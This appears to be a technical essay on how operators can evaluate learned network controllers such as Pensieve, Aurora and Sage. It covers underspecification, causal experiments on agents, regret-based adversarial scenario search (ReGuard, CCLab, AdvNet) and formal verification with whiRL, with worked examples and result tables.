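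Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was only 20 percent, so the drop in accuracy that all the copies shared was far larger than the differences between them. An operator who tested one copy on such images would have learned most of what she needed to know. These models were also classifiers, which don't act in a closed loop. Still, the problem arises wherever the training data leave something undetermined, as a set of video traces surely does. Two Pensieve networks could earn equal rewards on the same traces and still respond differently to a new kind of link.

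D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for each required behaviour explicitly. One way is to score groups of conditions separately instead of averaging across them. This can reveal a weakness that the average hides, but each group has fewer traces. If 20 of the 142 traces came from trains and all 20 were clean, the bound for trains would be about 14 percent.

### Finding the cause of a decision

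A log can also fail to show why a controller acts as it does. Suppose a congestion controller was trained on links that lost packets only when delay was rising. Its log shows that it slows down whenever packets are lost and delay is rising, but it could be responding to the delay, the loss or both. An operator who wants to use it on a radio link that drops packets at random needs to know which of these it responds to.

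In the DeepMind technical report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues built six small simulated worlds to show that such questions require experiments. In one of them, an agent (a program trained by reinforcement learning) walks through a T-shaped maze to collect a reward at the left or right end. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A had trained in mazes where each floor type always went with the same reward side. Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and reward side.

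In mazes where the floor matched the reward, both agents went left with a probability of 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. When the reward was on the left, agent B still went left with a probability of 0.996, but agent A's probability was only 0.536. When they changed the floor instead, agent A followed the floor almost every time and agent B about half the time, which showed that agent A had learned to follow the floor and ignore the reward.

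Two formulas show why more observation would not have helped. In both, f stands for the type of floor, and "do" marks a condition that the researchers set themselves:

P(left | reward left) = Σ_f P(left | f, reward left) · P(f | reward left)

P(left | do(reward left)) = Σ_f P(left | f, reward left) · P(f)

In the observed runs, a reward on the left always occurs with the same type of floor, so the upper sum has a single term, which is close to 1 for both agents. The lower sum also depends on how the agent behaves when the reward is on the left and the floor is of the other type. That combination never occurs in these runs, so even a million of them would not supply the missing probability. For an agent that follows only the floor, that probability is 0, and the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

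Moving things can also show that a test set is too narrow. In another of the six worlds, an agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter of a room collected the reward in 96.5 percent of ordinary tests. When the researchers moved the reward to the north, the agent collected it in 23 percent of tests.

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is thinking of the right experiment. The floor is easy to spot in a small maze, but they do not expect this to be so easy in general, and they did not know how to automate the process. The operator of the congestion controller has to suspect packet loss before she can vary it separately from delay. Logs from a live network are also biased, since they contain only the consequences of actions that the controller in charge chose.

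### How far chosen queries can go

A strong reply to these doubts is that an operator could, in principle, know Pensieve's policy completely by querying it. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed function, so the same 25 numbers always produce the same six probabilities. The number of possible states is finite on a computer, so an operator could record the policy's output for every one. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ states, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, which is too many to query in practice.

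The cost is also lower than the figure of 10²⁵ suggests, because the inputs depend on one another. For a given video, the number of chunks left determines the six sizes of the next chunk. Each past download time follows from the throughput and the bit rate of the chunk. That leaves eight throughputs and the buffer level at ten levels each, the last eight bit rates with six options each, and 48 positions in the video:

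10⁹ × 6⁸ × 48 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶

At a billion checks per second, this takes about two and a half years instead of 300 million years, and a thousand computers could finish it in a day. But ten levels are coarse. If throughput ranges up to 6 Mbps, neighbouring levels are about 600 Kbps apart, and performance could drop sharply between them. Using a hundred levels for the throughputs and the buffer would multiply the work by a billion.

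Assuming that the policy depends only on the last bit rate, the buffer level and the latest throughput would save far more queries. Six million would then cover all six bit rates with a thousand levels of each of the other two inputs. The 142 traces suggest that these three inputs nearly suffice, but another input might matter, especially at a cliff, where the policy's output changes abruptly. The operator would also need a limit on how fast the output can change between neighbouring queries, and no finite number of queries can establish one without a further assumption.

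No finite test of inputs and outputs can identify a completely unknown controller with hidden memory. Edward Moore proved this in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) for the class of all machines that have a finite number of internal states and respond to a sequence of inputs. For example, a congestion controller could behave exactly like Cubic for its first million decisions and then send at full speed. An operator who stopped testing after a million decisions would see only Cubic's behavior, and however long the test, another controller could switch after it ended.

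Moore's result applies only when the size of the machine is unknown. He also proved that if all the states of a given machine behave differently, an experiment of limited length can determine which state it ends in. The problem doesn't arise for Pensieve, because its policy keeps no record of the past beyond its 25 inputs. For a neural network that does have memory, the operator may know the size, but this helps little. A memory of 128 numbers with 32 bits each has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, so experiments that can't work on a machine of unknown size could in principle work on a real controller, but would take far too long to run.

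Engineers trust many components without complete knowledge of them. A company that buys disk drives relies on measured failure rates and does not ask how each drive works inside. That is reasonable partly because drives mostly fail separately, so the company can protect its data by keeping spare copies. Copies of a learned controller all run the same policy, so a condition that makes one copy fail will tend to do the same to every copy that meets it. An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 viewings could therefore reflect scattered failures or an outage in which every viewer in one city loses the picture on the same evening.

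### The network's part in the closed loop

Complete knowledge of a policy would still not be complete knowledge of what happens when it runs. The next state depends on the current state, the policy's action and the conditions in the network:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(sₜ), wₜ)

Here π is the policy, wₜ stands for the network conditions, and F describes how the network and the player respond. The operator can learn π by querying the policy, but she has to study her network to learn F and the likely values of w.

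The loop can also produce behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single output. Dethise and colleagues saw Pensieve's alternation between 750 and 1850 Kbps only when they ran it on a steady link. Déletang and colleagues built a clearer example in which an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and has to turn left or right at the end, depending on the cue. One of their agents had no internal memory, yet it chose correctly in about 98 percent of runs. It walked along the wall on the side it would need later, so its position served as its memory. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 11 percent for one cue and 0.4 percent for the other. An agent with internal memory still succeeded in 99.6 percent of runs after the push.

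Closed-loop experiments answer part of the question about stability, and with less effort than the 2019 list of open issues suggests. Pensieve's small losses at 81 constant bandwidths are decent evidence that it copes with steady links in the simulator. Adaptation is harder to test because bandwidth can change in endless ways during a viewing. The results also depend on how well the simulator matches the network. Aurora, for example, had trouble with real timing noise that no number of further runs in its training simulator would have revealed.

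Access to the weights makes π easier to study. The weights define the same function that unlimited queries would reveal, but a program can use them to analyze a whole range of inputs at once, including inputs that were never queried. The weights do not describe the operator's network.

### No yardstick in the output

Even with all four kinds of access, the operator may not know what the controller should have done. An output is a bit rate or a sending rate, and it doesn't show whether another choice would have been better. Dethise and colleagues could measure how much reward Pensieve lost on steady links only because the best possible reward is known there. They had no such figure for links that vary.

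In congestion control, a poor decision can look like a good one in the controller's log. Suppose a controller sends at 5 Mbps over a link that could carry 50. Its log shows a throughput of 5 Mbps, low delay and no loss, just as it would on a well-run 5 Mbps link. The log doesn't show the unused 45 Mbps, because the controller never tried to send that much. Similarly, only the comparison with BBR showed that the lossy link on which Sage backed off could carry far more.

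A heuristic that outperforms the learned controller therefore gives a lower bound on the controller's regret, which is the best achievable performance minus the controller's own in the same conditions. If BBR achieves 40 Mbps where the controller achieves 5, with delay and loss no worse, the regret is at least 35 Mbps, even if nobody knows the best achievable rate. But a controller that matches BBR may still be far from the best, since both could be poor in those conditions, so a policy stuck at a local maximum can pass every comparison the operator thinks to make.

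Consistency rules offer another partial check. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues argue that average reward over test scenarios is limited evidence about performance outside them. They built a tool for writing rules that an agent's reasoning should never break, and tried it on an agent that plays a two-lane strategy game. One rule was that a base cannot regain health, and another was that swapping the lanes should swap the agent's predictions. AI researchers who used the tool found previously unknown flaws. The tool needs an agent that plans by searching through readable future states, which Pensieve does not do, but an operator can apply the same idea to outputs alone. Suppose a routing controller sends 90 percent of its traffic over an idle link and 10 percent over a busy one of the same capacity. If the operator swaps the conditions of the two links and the newly idle one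 gets only 60 percent, then unless both splits perform equally well, she can tell that at least one of the decisions is wrong without knowing the best split.

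## Searching for the conditions in which a controller fails

An operator who replays recordings of her network learns about a failure only if the recordings contain the conditions that cause it. She can also run the controller on artificial scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of network conditions, for example a bandwidth for every half-second of a one-minute connection. She chooses a range for each property of the network, such as bandwidth, delay and packet loss, and generates scenarios within those ranges. There are too many possible scenarios to try them all, so she needs a way to choose which to run.

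### Random testing

The simplest method is to draw every value at random. If the controller fails in 1 percent of the scenarios within the chosen ranges, then by the rule of three, 300 random scenarios have a 95 percent chance of including a failure. Random testing therefore finds large failure regions quickly.

Random testing is much worse at finding failures that depend on a particular sequence of conditions. If a controller fails only when bandwidth stays in the lower half of its range for twenty steps in a row, a twenty-step scenario that draws each bandwidth independently has a 0.5²⁰ chance of triggering the failure, or about one in a million. Real networks produce such slumps far more often, because bandwidth usually stays close to what it was a moment earlier.

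Hè and colleagues also object that an operator who runs random tests for long enough will find some in which Sage does worse than BBR, but will have no guarantee that these are anywhere near the worst case.

### Searching for low reward

A directed search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to generate conditions in which a protocol performs badly, and tried this on video streaming and congestion control. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) used a genetic algorithm to test congestion controllers. A genetic algorithm starts with a set of random scenarios and scores each one by how badly the controller does. It keeps the most damaging scenarios, makes new ones by swapping segments between them and altering some values at random, and repeats the process.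 CC-Fuzz found a bug that makes BBR stall permanently. It also rediscovered a known attack on TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, in which short, well-timed bursts of traffic repeatedly force a sender to stop.

If a search scores conditions by how low the controller's reward falls, it can simply cut the link's throughput to zero or drop every packet, as Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvNet*. Every controller fails on such a link, so the operator learns nothing about the one she is testing. Gilad and colleagues instead set out to find conditions in which good performance is still feasible. Hè and colleagues, who later used their method for comparison, describe it as searching directly for conditions that degrade the controller.

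Pensieve's QoE formula can be applied to a small example with two links and two policies. The narrow link carries 150 Kbps, half the lowest bit rate. A four-second chunk at 300 Kbps takes eight seconds to download over it, so playback stalls for four seconds per chunk, and the reward per chunk is 0.3 − 4.3 × 4 = −16.9. The wide link carries a steady 2850 Kbps. Suppose a learned controller and a heuristic both choose 300 Kbps on the narrow link, but on the wide link the learned controller chooses 750 Kbps and the heuristic chooses 2850 Kbps.

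| Link | Learned controller, reward per chunk | Heuristic, reward per chunk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 Kbps | −16.9 | −16.9 | 0 |
| 2850 Kbps | 0.75 | 2.85 | 2.1 |

Searching for the largest difference finds the wide link, where the learned controller wastes most of the capacity, while a search for the lowest reward finds the narrow link, where no bit rate would have helped.

### Regret and the choice of reference

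The difference in the last column is the learned controller's regret, measured against the heuristic. Let J(π; e) be the expected return of policy π in scenario e, and let Π be a set of reference policies. The regret of π in e is

R(e) = max_{π′∈Π} J(π′; e) − J(π; e).

In an outage, the controller and the comparison policy both perform badly, so the regret is small. The regret is large only when the controller does badly in conditions where the other policy does well.

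The result depends on what the operator compares the controller with. Ahmed and colleagues sometimes compare a congestion controller with the full bandwidth of the link, which no sender can match because none can detect a rise in bandwidth immediately. In other tests they compare it with a second controller, whose performance is achievable by definition. They tested 17 congestion controllers from the Linux kernel against one another and found damaging scenarios in 448 of 544 comparisons. They also found scenarios in which the first version of BBR had more than five times the throughput of the third. An operator who keeps her heuristic therefore still faces conditions in which it fails, and she may know no more about them than about the conditions in which a learned controller fails.

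### How ReGuard searches

ReGuard combines regret with a reinforcement-learning search. The operator first defines the permitted scenarios, which can include limits on each network condition, how fast it changes, and how queues behave. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) saw the need for such limits when they let a search choose any bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps at every step. The bandwidth jumped back and forth between the extremes in consecutive steps, which hurt performance but taught them little about the controller. They then limited the average change from step to step. If the limits are too loose, the search finds failures that will never occur on the operator's network, and if they are too tight, it misses some that will.

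The search is a learned program, separate from the controller it tests, that builds a scenario one step at a time. At each step it observes the state the controller has reached, chooses the next network conditions, and receives a reward based on the controller's regret. For Pensieve it chooses the bandwidth for each chunk. For Sage it chooses the link's bandwidth and, in some configurations, the delay and packet loss, including short bursts of loss within a step. The bandwidth scale is logarithmic, so going from 1 to 2 Mbps is as large a step as going from 50 to 100. Hè and colleagues also tested Park, a learned load balancer that assigns each arriving job to one of ten servers, by having the search choose when the next job arrives and how large it is.

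For each scenario, ReGuard measures regret against the best of several references. Sage's references are BBR, Cubic and an older heuristic called NewReno. Park's are three simple rules: send a job to the server that would finish it soonest, to the server with the shortest queue, or to the fastest server. Using the best of several heuristics helps because each one performs poorly in some scenarios.

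Pensieve's reference instead tries every sequence of bit rates for the next K chunks and picks the best one. With K = 5 there are 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences, compared with about 2 × 10³⁷ for the whole video. But the reference uses the actual bandwidth of those K chunks, which no player can know in advance, so part of Pensieve's measured regret comes from not knowing future bandwidth.

A fair comparison of congestion controllers requires the same link conditions for each one. They can't share one link, because they would compete for its capacity and add to the queueing delay that the others measure. ReGuard therefore runs Sage and each reference controller in separate copies of Mahimahi, an emulator that sends real packets over an artificial link. Each copy has its own queue and connection. ReGuard changes all the links at the same moment, checks that the new settings took effect, and discards the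 step if the copies are no longer in sync.

This synchronisation is hard to achieve. Ahmed and colleagues gave up on reinforcement learning because small timing differences made it unclear which conditions an action had applied to. AdvNet generates each complete scenario before running it, mostly with a genetic algorithm. This is simpler, but the search can't respond to what the controller does during a run.

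### What the search found

Hè and colleagues compared ReGuard with random testing, with Gilad and colleagues' method and with two others. One was Indago, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella that learns to predict failures from a controller's training episodes and searches where the prediction is high. The other was *Genet* (2022), which chooses training conditions in which the current policy still has room to improve. The table lists the mean regret for each controller:

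| Controller | ReGuard's scenarios | Strongest alternative | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (logarithm of the QoE gap) | 4.84 | 4.00 (random) | 1.09 |
| Sage (loss in score) | 63.8% | 40.7% (random) | 1.7% |
| Park (extra completion time) | 43.5% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues) | 0.3% |

According to the results section of the paper's second version, ReGuard's gaps are 1.6 to 7.0 times as large as those of the strongest alternative. The abstract gives a loss of 43 to 64 percent for all three controllers, but the results include percentages only for Park and Sage, and these measure different things. Park's percentage is an increase in cost, which can exceed 100 percent and reached 204 percent in the worst scenario.

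Sage's score weights throughput at 0.60 and low delay at 0.25, and subtracts 0.15 times the packet loss, so the maximum is 0.85. A controller that sent almost nothing would keep the queue empty and still score about 0.25, which is 71 percent below the maximum. Sage's mean loss in score, 63.8 percent, is close to that. If Sage kept its delay low and the best heuristic scored near the maximum, the published weights imply that Sage used only about a tenth of the capacity on average. This is consistent with the case in which Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than BBR's.

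In another scenario, the link's bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps. Sage cut its congestion window, the amount of data it may have in transit, from 261 packets to 11, and took 9.15 seconds to get back to half the earlier size. BBR took 50 milliseconds. This comparison makes BBR look better than it should, because a large window causes long delays on a slow link. At 5 Mbps, 1,100 packets of 1,500 bytes would take about 2.6 seconds to cross the link. Sage's slow recovery after the bandwidth returned to 150 Mbps is better evidence against it. BBR's window exceeded 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

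The Park result is the easiest to interpret because a better choice was available without any knowledge of the future. In one scenario, a stream of small jobs followed a few bursts of large ones, and Park sent 97 percent of the small jobs to slow servers. The rule that picks the server with the earliest completion time sent 81 percent of them to fast servers. Across all of ReGuard's Park scenarios, at least one fast server was idle at 98 percent of the decisions.

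Pensieve's result needs more caution. Hè and colleagues use a logarithm because long stalls make the difference in QoE very large. The published ratios imply base 10, so 4.84 corresponds to a gap of about 69,000 QoE points. At 4.3 points per second, that equals about 16,000 seconds, or four and a half hours, of additional stalling. A single decision can cause all of it. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve requested a chunk at 4300 Kbps over a link that carried 1 Kbps, where the reference chose 300 Kbps. No viewer would wait for either chunk, because at that speed the smaller one takes 20 minutes to download and the larger one almost five hours.

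ReGuard's sevenfold advantage over random testing may therefore mean little here. The same mistake on a 7 Kbps link would produce a gap one seventh as large, so a search can multiply the gap just by lowering the bandwidth. Pensieve does have a weakness on slow links. In the scenarios that Hè and colleagues analysed, it chose a higher bit rate than the reference in 21 percent of its decisions, averaging 1073 Kbps in those cases against the reference's 309 Kbps. But Pensieve's designers had excluded traces that ever fell to 0.2 Mbps. An operator would learn more from a search with a realistic minimum bandwidth.

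Random testing did surprisingly well on two of the three controllers. For Pensieve, the other directed methods scored between 1.19 and 1.29, hardly more than ordinary traces. The ReGuard team ran the competing methods itself, and Genet was designed for training rather than for finding the worst case. Still, an operator who tested only on random links would have found that Sage can lose 41 percent of its achievable score. Hè and colleagues suggest that the flaws of learned policies cover contiguous regions, which would make them easier to find by chance.

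### What the guarantee covers

Hè and colleagues prove a theorem about how the regret that ReGuard finds relates to the worst case. Let R(e) be the true regret in scenario e, measured against the best policy, and R̂(e) the regret against the best reference that ReGuard runs. The search returns the scenario ẽ, while the true worst case is e\*. Two errors separate them:

- ε is the search error, the amount by which R̂(ẽ) can fall short of the largest R̂ in any permitted scenario.
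- δ(e\*) is the reference error, the amount by which the best reference can fall short of the best policy in the worst case.

The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e\*) − ε ≥ R(e\*) − δ(e\*) − ε.

The first holds because a weaker reference can only make the regret look smaller. The second follows from the definition of ε, and the third from the definition of δ.

The left end of the chain is useful to an operator because it holds however poor the search or the references were. If ReGuard finds a scenario with a regret of 30 points, the worst case is at least 30 points. The right end, R̂(ẽ) + ε + δ(e\*), is an upper limit on the worst case, but she can't calculate it. Calculating ε requires the largest regret in any permitted scenario, which is what she was looking for, and calculating δ(e\*) requires the best policy for a scenario she may never have found. If ε and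 δ(e\*) are 5 and 10 points, the worst case is at most 45 points, but if they are 40 and 20, it could be 90. Hè and colleagues state that the theorem is conditional and do not claim that a reinforcement-learning search always gets close to the optimum.

A directed search that finds no failure therefore doesn't prove that none exists. When R̂(ẽ) = 0, the worst case lies between zero and the sum of two unknown errors. The operator has reason to run a random test as well, because if it finds no failures, it gives her an upper bound on the failure rate for scenarios drawn in the same way. A directed search can't give her that bound because it doesn't sample scenarios at random.

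In the formal statement, "best policy" means the best policy in the set Π. If Π contains only BBR, Cubic and NewReno, δ is zero because ReGuard runs all three, but the theorem then covers only regret against those three. A comparison with everything achievable requires a much larger Π, for which δ is unknown.

Even the lower bound holds only if the measurements are accurate. Emulated runs vary because of small timing differences, and the scenario with the highest observed score is likely to be one whose score was raised by chance. Suppose 100 scenarios all have a true regret of 30 points, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 measurements will be about 42 or 43 on average. When Ahmed and colleagues retested the top scenario in AdvNet, its score was on average significantly lower. They now spend a tenth of the computing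 time on repeat tests. They measure the 25 best scenarios again, drop the lower half, and continue until five or fewer remain, which they then test repeatedly. This improved the result by 26 percent over taking the highest score. Before relying on a scenario, an operator should run it several more times and use only the new measurements.

### Learned and hand-written controllers under stress

CCLab provides the broadest comparison so far of learned and heuristic congestion controllers under such searches. Chen and colleagues tested two learned controllers (Orca and Canopy) and four heuristics (Cubic, Vegas, Illinois and LP). For each controller, they trained a separate search that varied the link's bandwidth to make the controller use as small a share of it as possible. The search also had to keep queueing delay at least as high as in random scenarios, because otherwise low utilisation might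 only reflect a sensible trade-off of bandwidth for shorter queues.

They then ran every controller on all six resulting scenarios, with these results for the percentage of bandwidth used:

| Controller | Random scenarios | Scenario built for it | Worst of the six | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12 |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7 |
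| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 19 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18 |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than heuristics. The learned controllers Orca and Canopy changed their congestion windows far more sharply than the heuristics did and followed changes in bandwidth more closely, although Chen and colleagues had first suspected that learned controllers adjust their sending more smoothly. LP's large loss is partly deliberate, because its designers built it for background traffic that should yield to all other traffic.

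The margin depends on scenarios that one search found and another missed. Cubic lost only 8 points on the scenario built for it, but 19 on the one built for Vegas, where its queueing delay was still above the required minimum. The search aimed at Cubic had therefore missed a much worse permitted scenario, which is an example of the error ε. The learned controllers' advantage is much less clear if each controller is judged only on its own scenario, because Orca and Canopy then lose 10 and 7 points, and the heuristics lose between 8 and 17.

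In the same data, Orca had its lowest utilisation in one scenario and a larger regret in another. Its lowest utilisation, 83.5 percent, came in the scenario built for Illinois, but no other controller exceeded 85.4 percent there, so Orca's regret relative to these rivals was at most 2 points. In the scenario built for Orca, it used 85.5 percent of the bandwidth, while Cubic used 95.4 percent with less delay. An operator who now runs Cubic would care more about the second result.

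In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the network unchanged but introduced errors of up to 50 percent into one of the controllers' inputs, the shortest round-trip time measured so far. Utilisation fell by 3 points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 10 for Vegas and 15 for BBR. They present this as a test of sensitivity to one measurement, since real networks seldom produce such errors.

CCLab's favourable conclusion about learned controllers is compatible with ReGuard's results for Sage. Chen and colleagues did not test Sage, and their network scenarios varied only bandwidth, with link delay fixed at 10 milliseconds. Sage fell 94 percent behind BBR on a link that also dropped packets intermittently, a condition CCLab's search could not generate.

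## Proving properties of a trained controller

When a search for failures finds nothing, an operator can't tell whether the controller is sound or the search was weak. Verification settles the question for requirements the operator can state precisely. A program called a solver analyses the neural network's weights. It either proves that the network meets the requirement for every input in a stated range or produces a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the requirement. The range contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the solver has to analyse many of them together.

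### Turning a requirement into a property

Suppose an operator wants a congestion controller to slow down when a link drops a large share of its packets. A solver can check this only after someone has put numbers on "slow down" and "a large share". Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, wrote a property of this kind for Aurora. Their copy of Aurora reads three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes, and the property limits all 30 numbers:

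| Input | Meaning | Range in the property |
|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient | How fast the delay is changing | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Latency ratio | Delay divided by the lowest delay so far | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Sending ratio | Packets sent divided by packets that arrived | 2 or more |

For all inputs in these ranges, Aurora's output must be negative, which lowers its sending rate. The ranges describe a link that loses at least half the packets even though almost no queue has formed, as happens when the buffer is too small to hold a queue.

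The solver receives the neural network, the permitted input ranges and the opposite of the required output. It then searches those ranges for an input that makes Aurora keep or raise its rate. Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their choice of constants was "fairly ad hoc". The property doesn't include a link with a latency ratio of 1.02, so a proof would not cover Aurora's behaviour there. The operator can widen the ranges, but she may then get counterexamples from conditions in which keeping the rate unchanged was reasonable. She also has to think of the requirement herself, because proofs of other properties may not rule out a failure that nobody anticipated.

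### Checking a whole range at once

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a solver covers a range. Its output is

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Many learned controllers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs like these, only more of them. Let x₁ lie between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The property is that the score stays above −0.6.

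The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network:

| Range of x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

A single pass over the whole range shows only that the score is between −1 and 3. This doesn't prove the property, because a score of −1 would violate it. No input produces that score. The method arrives at −1 by subtracting the highest value of x₁ − x₂, which requires x₁ to be 2, from the lowest value of x₁ + x₂, which requires x₁ to be 1. Halving the range of x₁ reduces this error. The score can't fall below −0.5 on either half, which proves the property for the whole range.

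In this example neither sum is ever negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the score is 2x₂, whose true range is 0 to 2. If the solver cuts the range of x₁ into pieces of width w, the lower bound on each piece near x₂ = 0 is −w. It would therefore need 11 equal pieces to prove that the score stays above −0.1, and no finite number would prove that the score is never negative, even though it never is. Splitting also takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of Pensieve's 25 inputs once produces more than 33 million pieces.

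Other solvers consider two cases for every ReLU, where it either passes its input on or returns zero. Once the solver fixes the case for each ReLU, the network is a linear formula that the solver can check exactly. Only one combination of cases is possible in the example, so such a solver would immediately prove that the score is never negative. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ for the 48 neurons in Aurora. Solvers therefore use bounds like those in the table to discard most combinations early. This works for many network controllers because they are small. Eliyahu and colleagues list 384 neurons for Pensieve and 20 for DeepRM, the job scheduler.

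### Following the controller over several decisions

Kazak and colleagues made the first attempts to verify Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM in a 2019 workshop paper. Eliyahu and colleagues later wrote that the paper's evaluation amounted to checking single decisions. An operator running a controller in a closed loop also needs to know about sequences of decisions, because one video chunk at a low bit rate hardly matters to a viewer, but a whole video at that rate does.

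The follow-up tool, whiRL, uses bounded model checking to check sequences of decisions. It joins k copies of the neural network, one for each decision, and adds rules for how the state can change between decisions. For Aurora, each new state must contain the latest nine entries of the previous history and one new entry. The tool then searches for a violation within k steps of a permitted starting state.

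The rules leave the new entry almost entirely open, so the delay can jump in ways that no real link would produce. Eliyahu and colleagues chose this deliberately. If no behaviour the rules allow can trigger a violation, a real network can't trigger one either, provided the rules allow everything real networks do. But a counterexample may depend on impossible network behaviour. An operator would have to replay it in a simulator or on a test network to find out whether it matters.

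Some requirements, such as lowering the rate under heavy loss, apply to every decision. Others only require the controller to do the right thing eventually. For these, whiRL looks for a loop of states in which the controller could stay forever without doing it. Pensieve can't enter such a loop because one of its inputs counts down the remaining chunks, so whiRL instead checks whether poor choices can continue for a given number of chunks.

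If whiRL finds no violation within k steps, there may still be one at step k + 1. The check soon becomes too slow as k grows, because every step adds another copy of the neural network. For one property of Aurora, the solver needed seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, it timed out after 24 hours.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented whiRL 2.0, which can also prove properties for runs of any length. It uses a method called k-induction, in which the solver looks for k consecutive bad decisions starting from any state, including states the controller could never reach. If no such sequence exists, the controller can never make k bad decisions in a row, no matter how long it has been running.

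For Aurora on an excellent link, a decision is bad if it doesn't raise the rate. If the solver proves that two consecutive decisions can't both be bad, Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions while the link stays excellent. If the solver finds two consecutive bad decisions, the result may be inconclusive, because the controller might never reach the state in which they start. The tool then tries a larger k, alternating with bounded model checking in case the property is false.

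### Results for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

The two versions of the tool gave these results:

| Requirement | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora doesn't keep the same rate forever on an excellent link | No violation for k up to 10 | Not reported |
| Aurora eventually raises its rate on an excellent link | Violated (k = 2) | Proved (k = 2) |
| Aurora lowers its rate at once under heavy loss without a queue | Violated (k = 1) | Not reported |
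| Aurora eventually lowers its rate if that loss persists | No violation for k up to 8 | Proved (k = 5) |
| Pensieve leaves the lowest bit rate when chunks arrive quickly | Violated (k = 2 to 8) | Not reported |
| Pensieve avoids high bit rates when chunks arrive slowly | No violation for k from 2 to 8 | Proved under assumptions (k = 1) |
| DeepRM doesn't wait when there is room for the small jobs in its queue | Proved | Proved |
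| DeepRM waits when the cluster is full | Violated | Proved never to hold with a queue of identical jobs |

Eliyahu and colleagues found a counterexample in which Aurora, on an excellent link, keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Amir and colleagues then proved, for what they describe as the same property, that Aurora always eventually raises its rate on such a link. These results can't both be true of one neural network, because the counterexample contains two consecutive bad decisions that the proof rules out. The two studies may have used different trained copies, but Amir and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A proof applies only to one particular set of weights, so an operator should repeat the verification whenever she retrains the controller.

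Neither study examined Aurora exactly as its designers built it. The original network uses a smooth function called the hyperbolic tangent, which the underlying solver, Marabou, can't handle. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the controller, which then earned similar rewards. They warn against treating their negative results as conclusions about the original systems, partly because of such changes and partly because some of these systems have separate rules that override the neural network.

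whiRL found runs on a fast connection in which Pensieve selected 300 Kbps for every chunk after the first, in videos up to 36 seconds long. This is surprising because Dethise and colleagues had measured a loss of less than 0.15 per chunk on every steady link they tried. However, whiRL examined a newly trained copy and could use any download times shorter than a chunk's duration, including sequences that a steady link would never produce. Eliyahu and colleagues speculate that Pensieve's heavy penalty for stalls made it cautious on slow links at the expense of its performance on fast ones.

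The proof about slow links is narrower than its wording in the table suggests. In the formula that Amir and colleagues checked, the buffer holds four seconds of video and all eight past downloads took the same time, which ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The proof shows only that the highest bit rate, 4300 Kbps, is never Pensieve's most probable choice. Pensieve could therefore request 2850 Kbps on such a link without violating the property. The proof also doesn't cover download times that vary, such as 5, 12 and 7 seconds.

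The proof also assumes that Pensieve always takes its most probable action, whereas the original controller draws its action at random from the six probabilities. If it gave 4300 Kbps a 10 percent probability in such a state, the property would still hold, but over eight chunks in similar states the controller would have a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of requesting 4300 Kbps at least once. An operator can avoid this by deploying the controller without random choices, as long as she also measures its performance in that form. Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck, so removing it may affect performance.

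DeepRM's violations turned out to be its normal behaviour. Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue is filled with five identical jobs, then at every level of processor and memory use, DeepRM gives starting the second job a higher probability than waiting. Waiting is therefore never its most probable choice, even when the cluster has no room for another job. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that processor and memory use hardly affect DeepRM's choices. The table omits a fourth DeepRM requirement, that it start a single large job on an empty cluster, because Eliyahu and colleagues list it as violated and then describe it as proved.

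### Finding the limits of good behaviour

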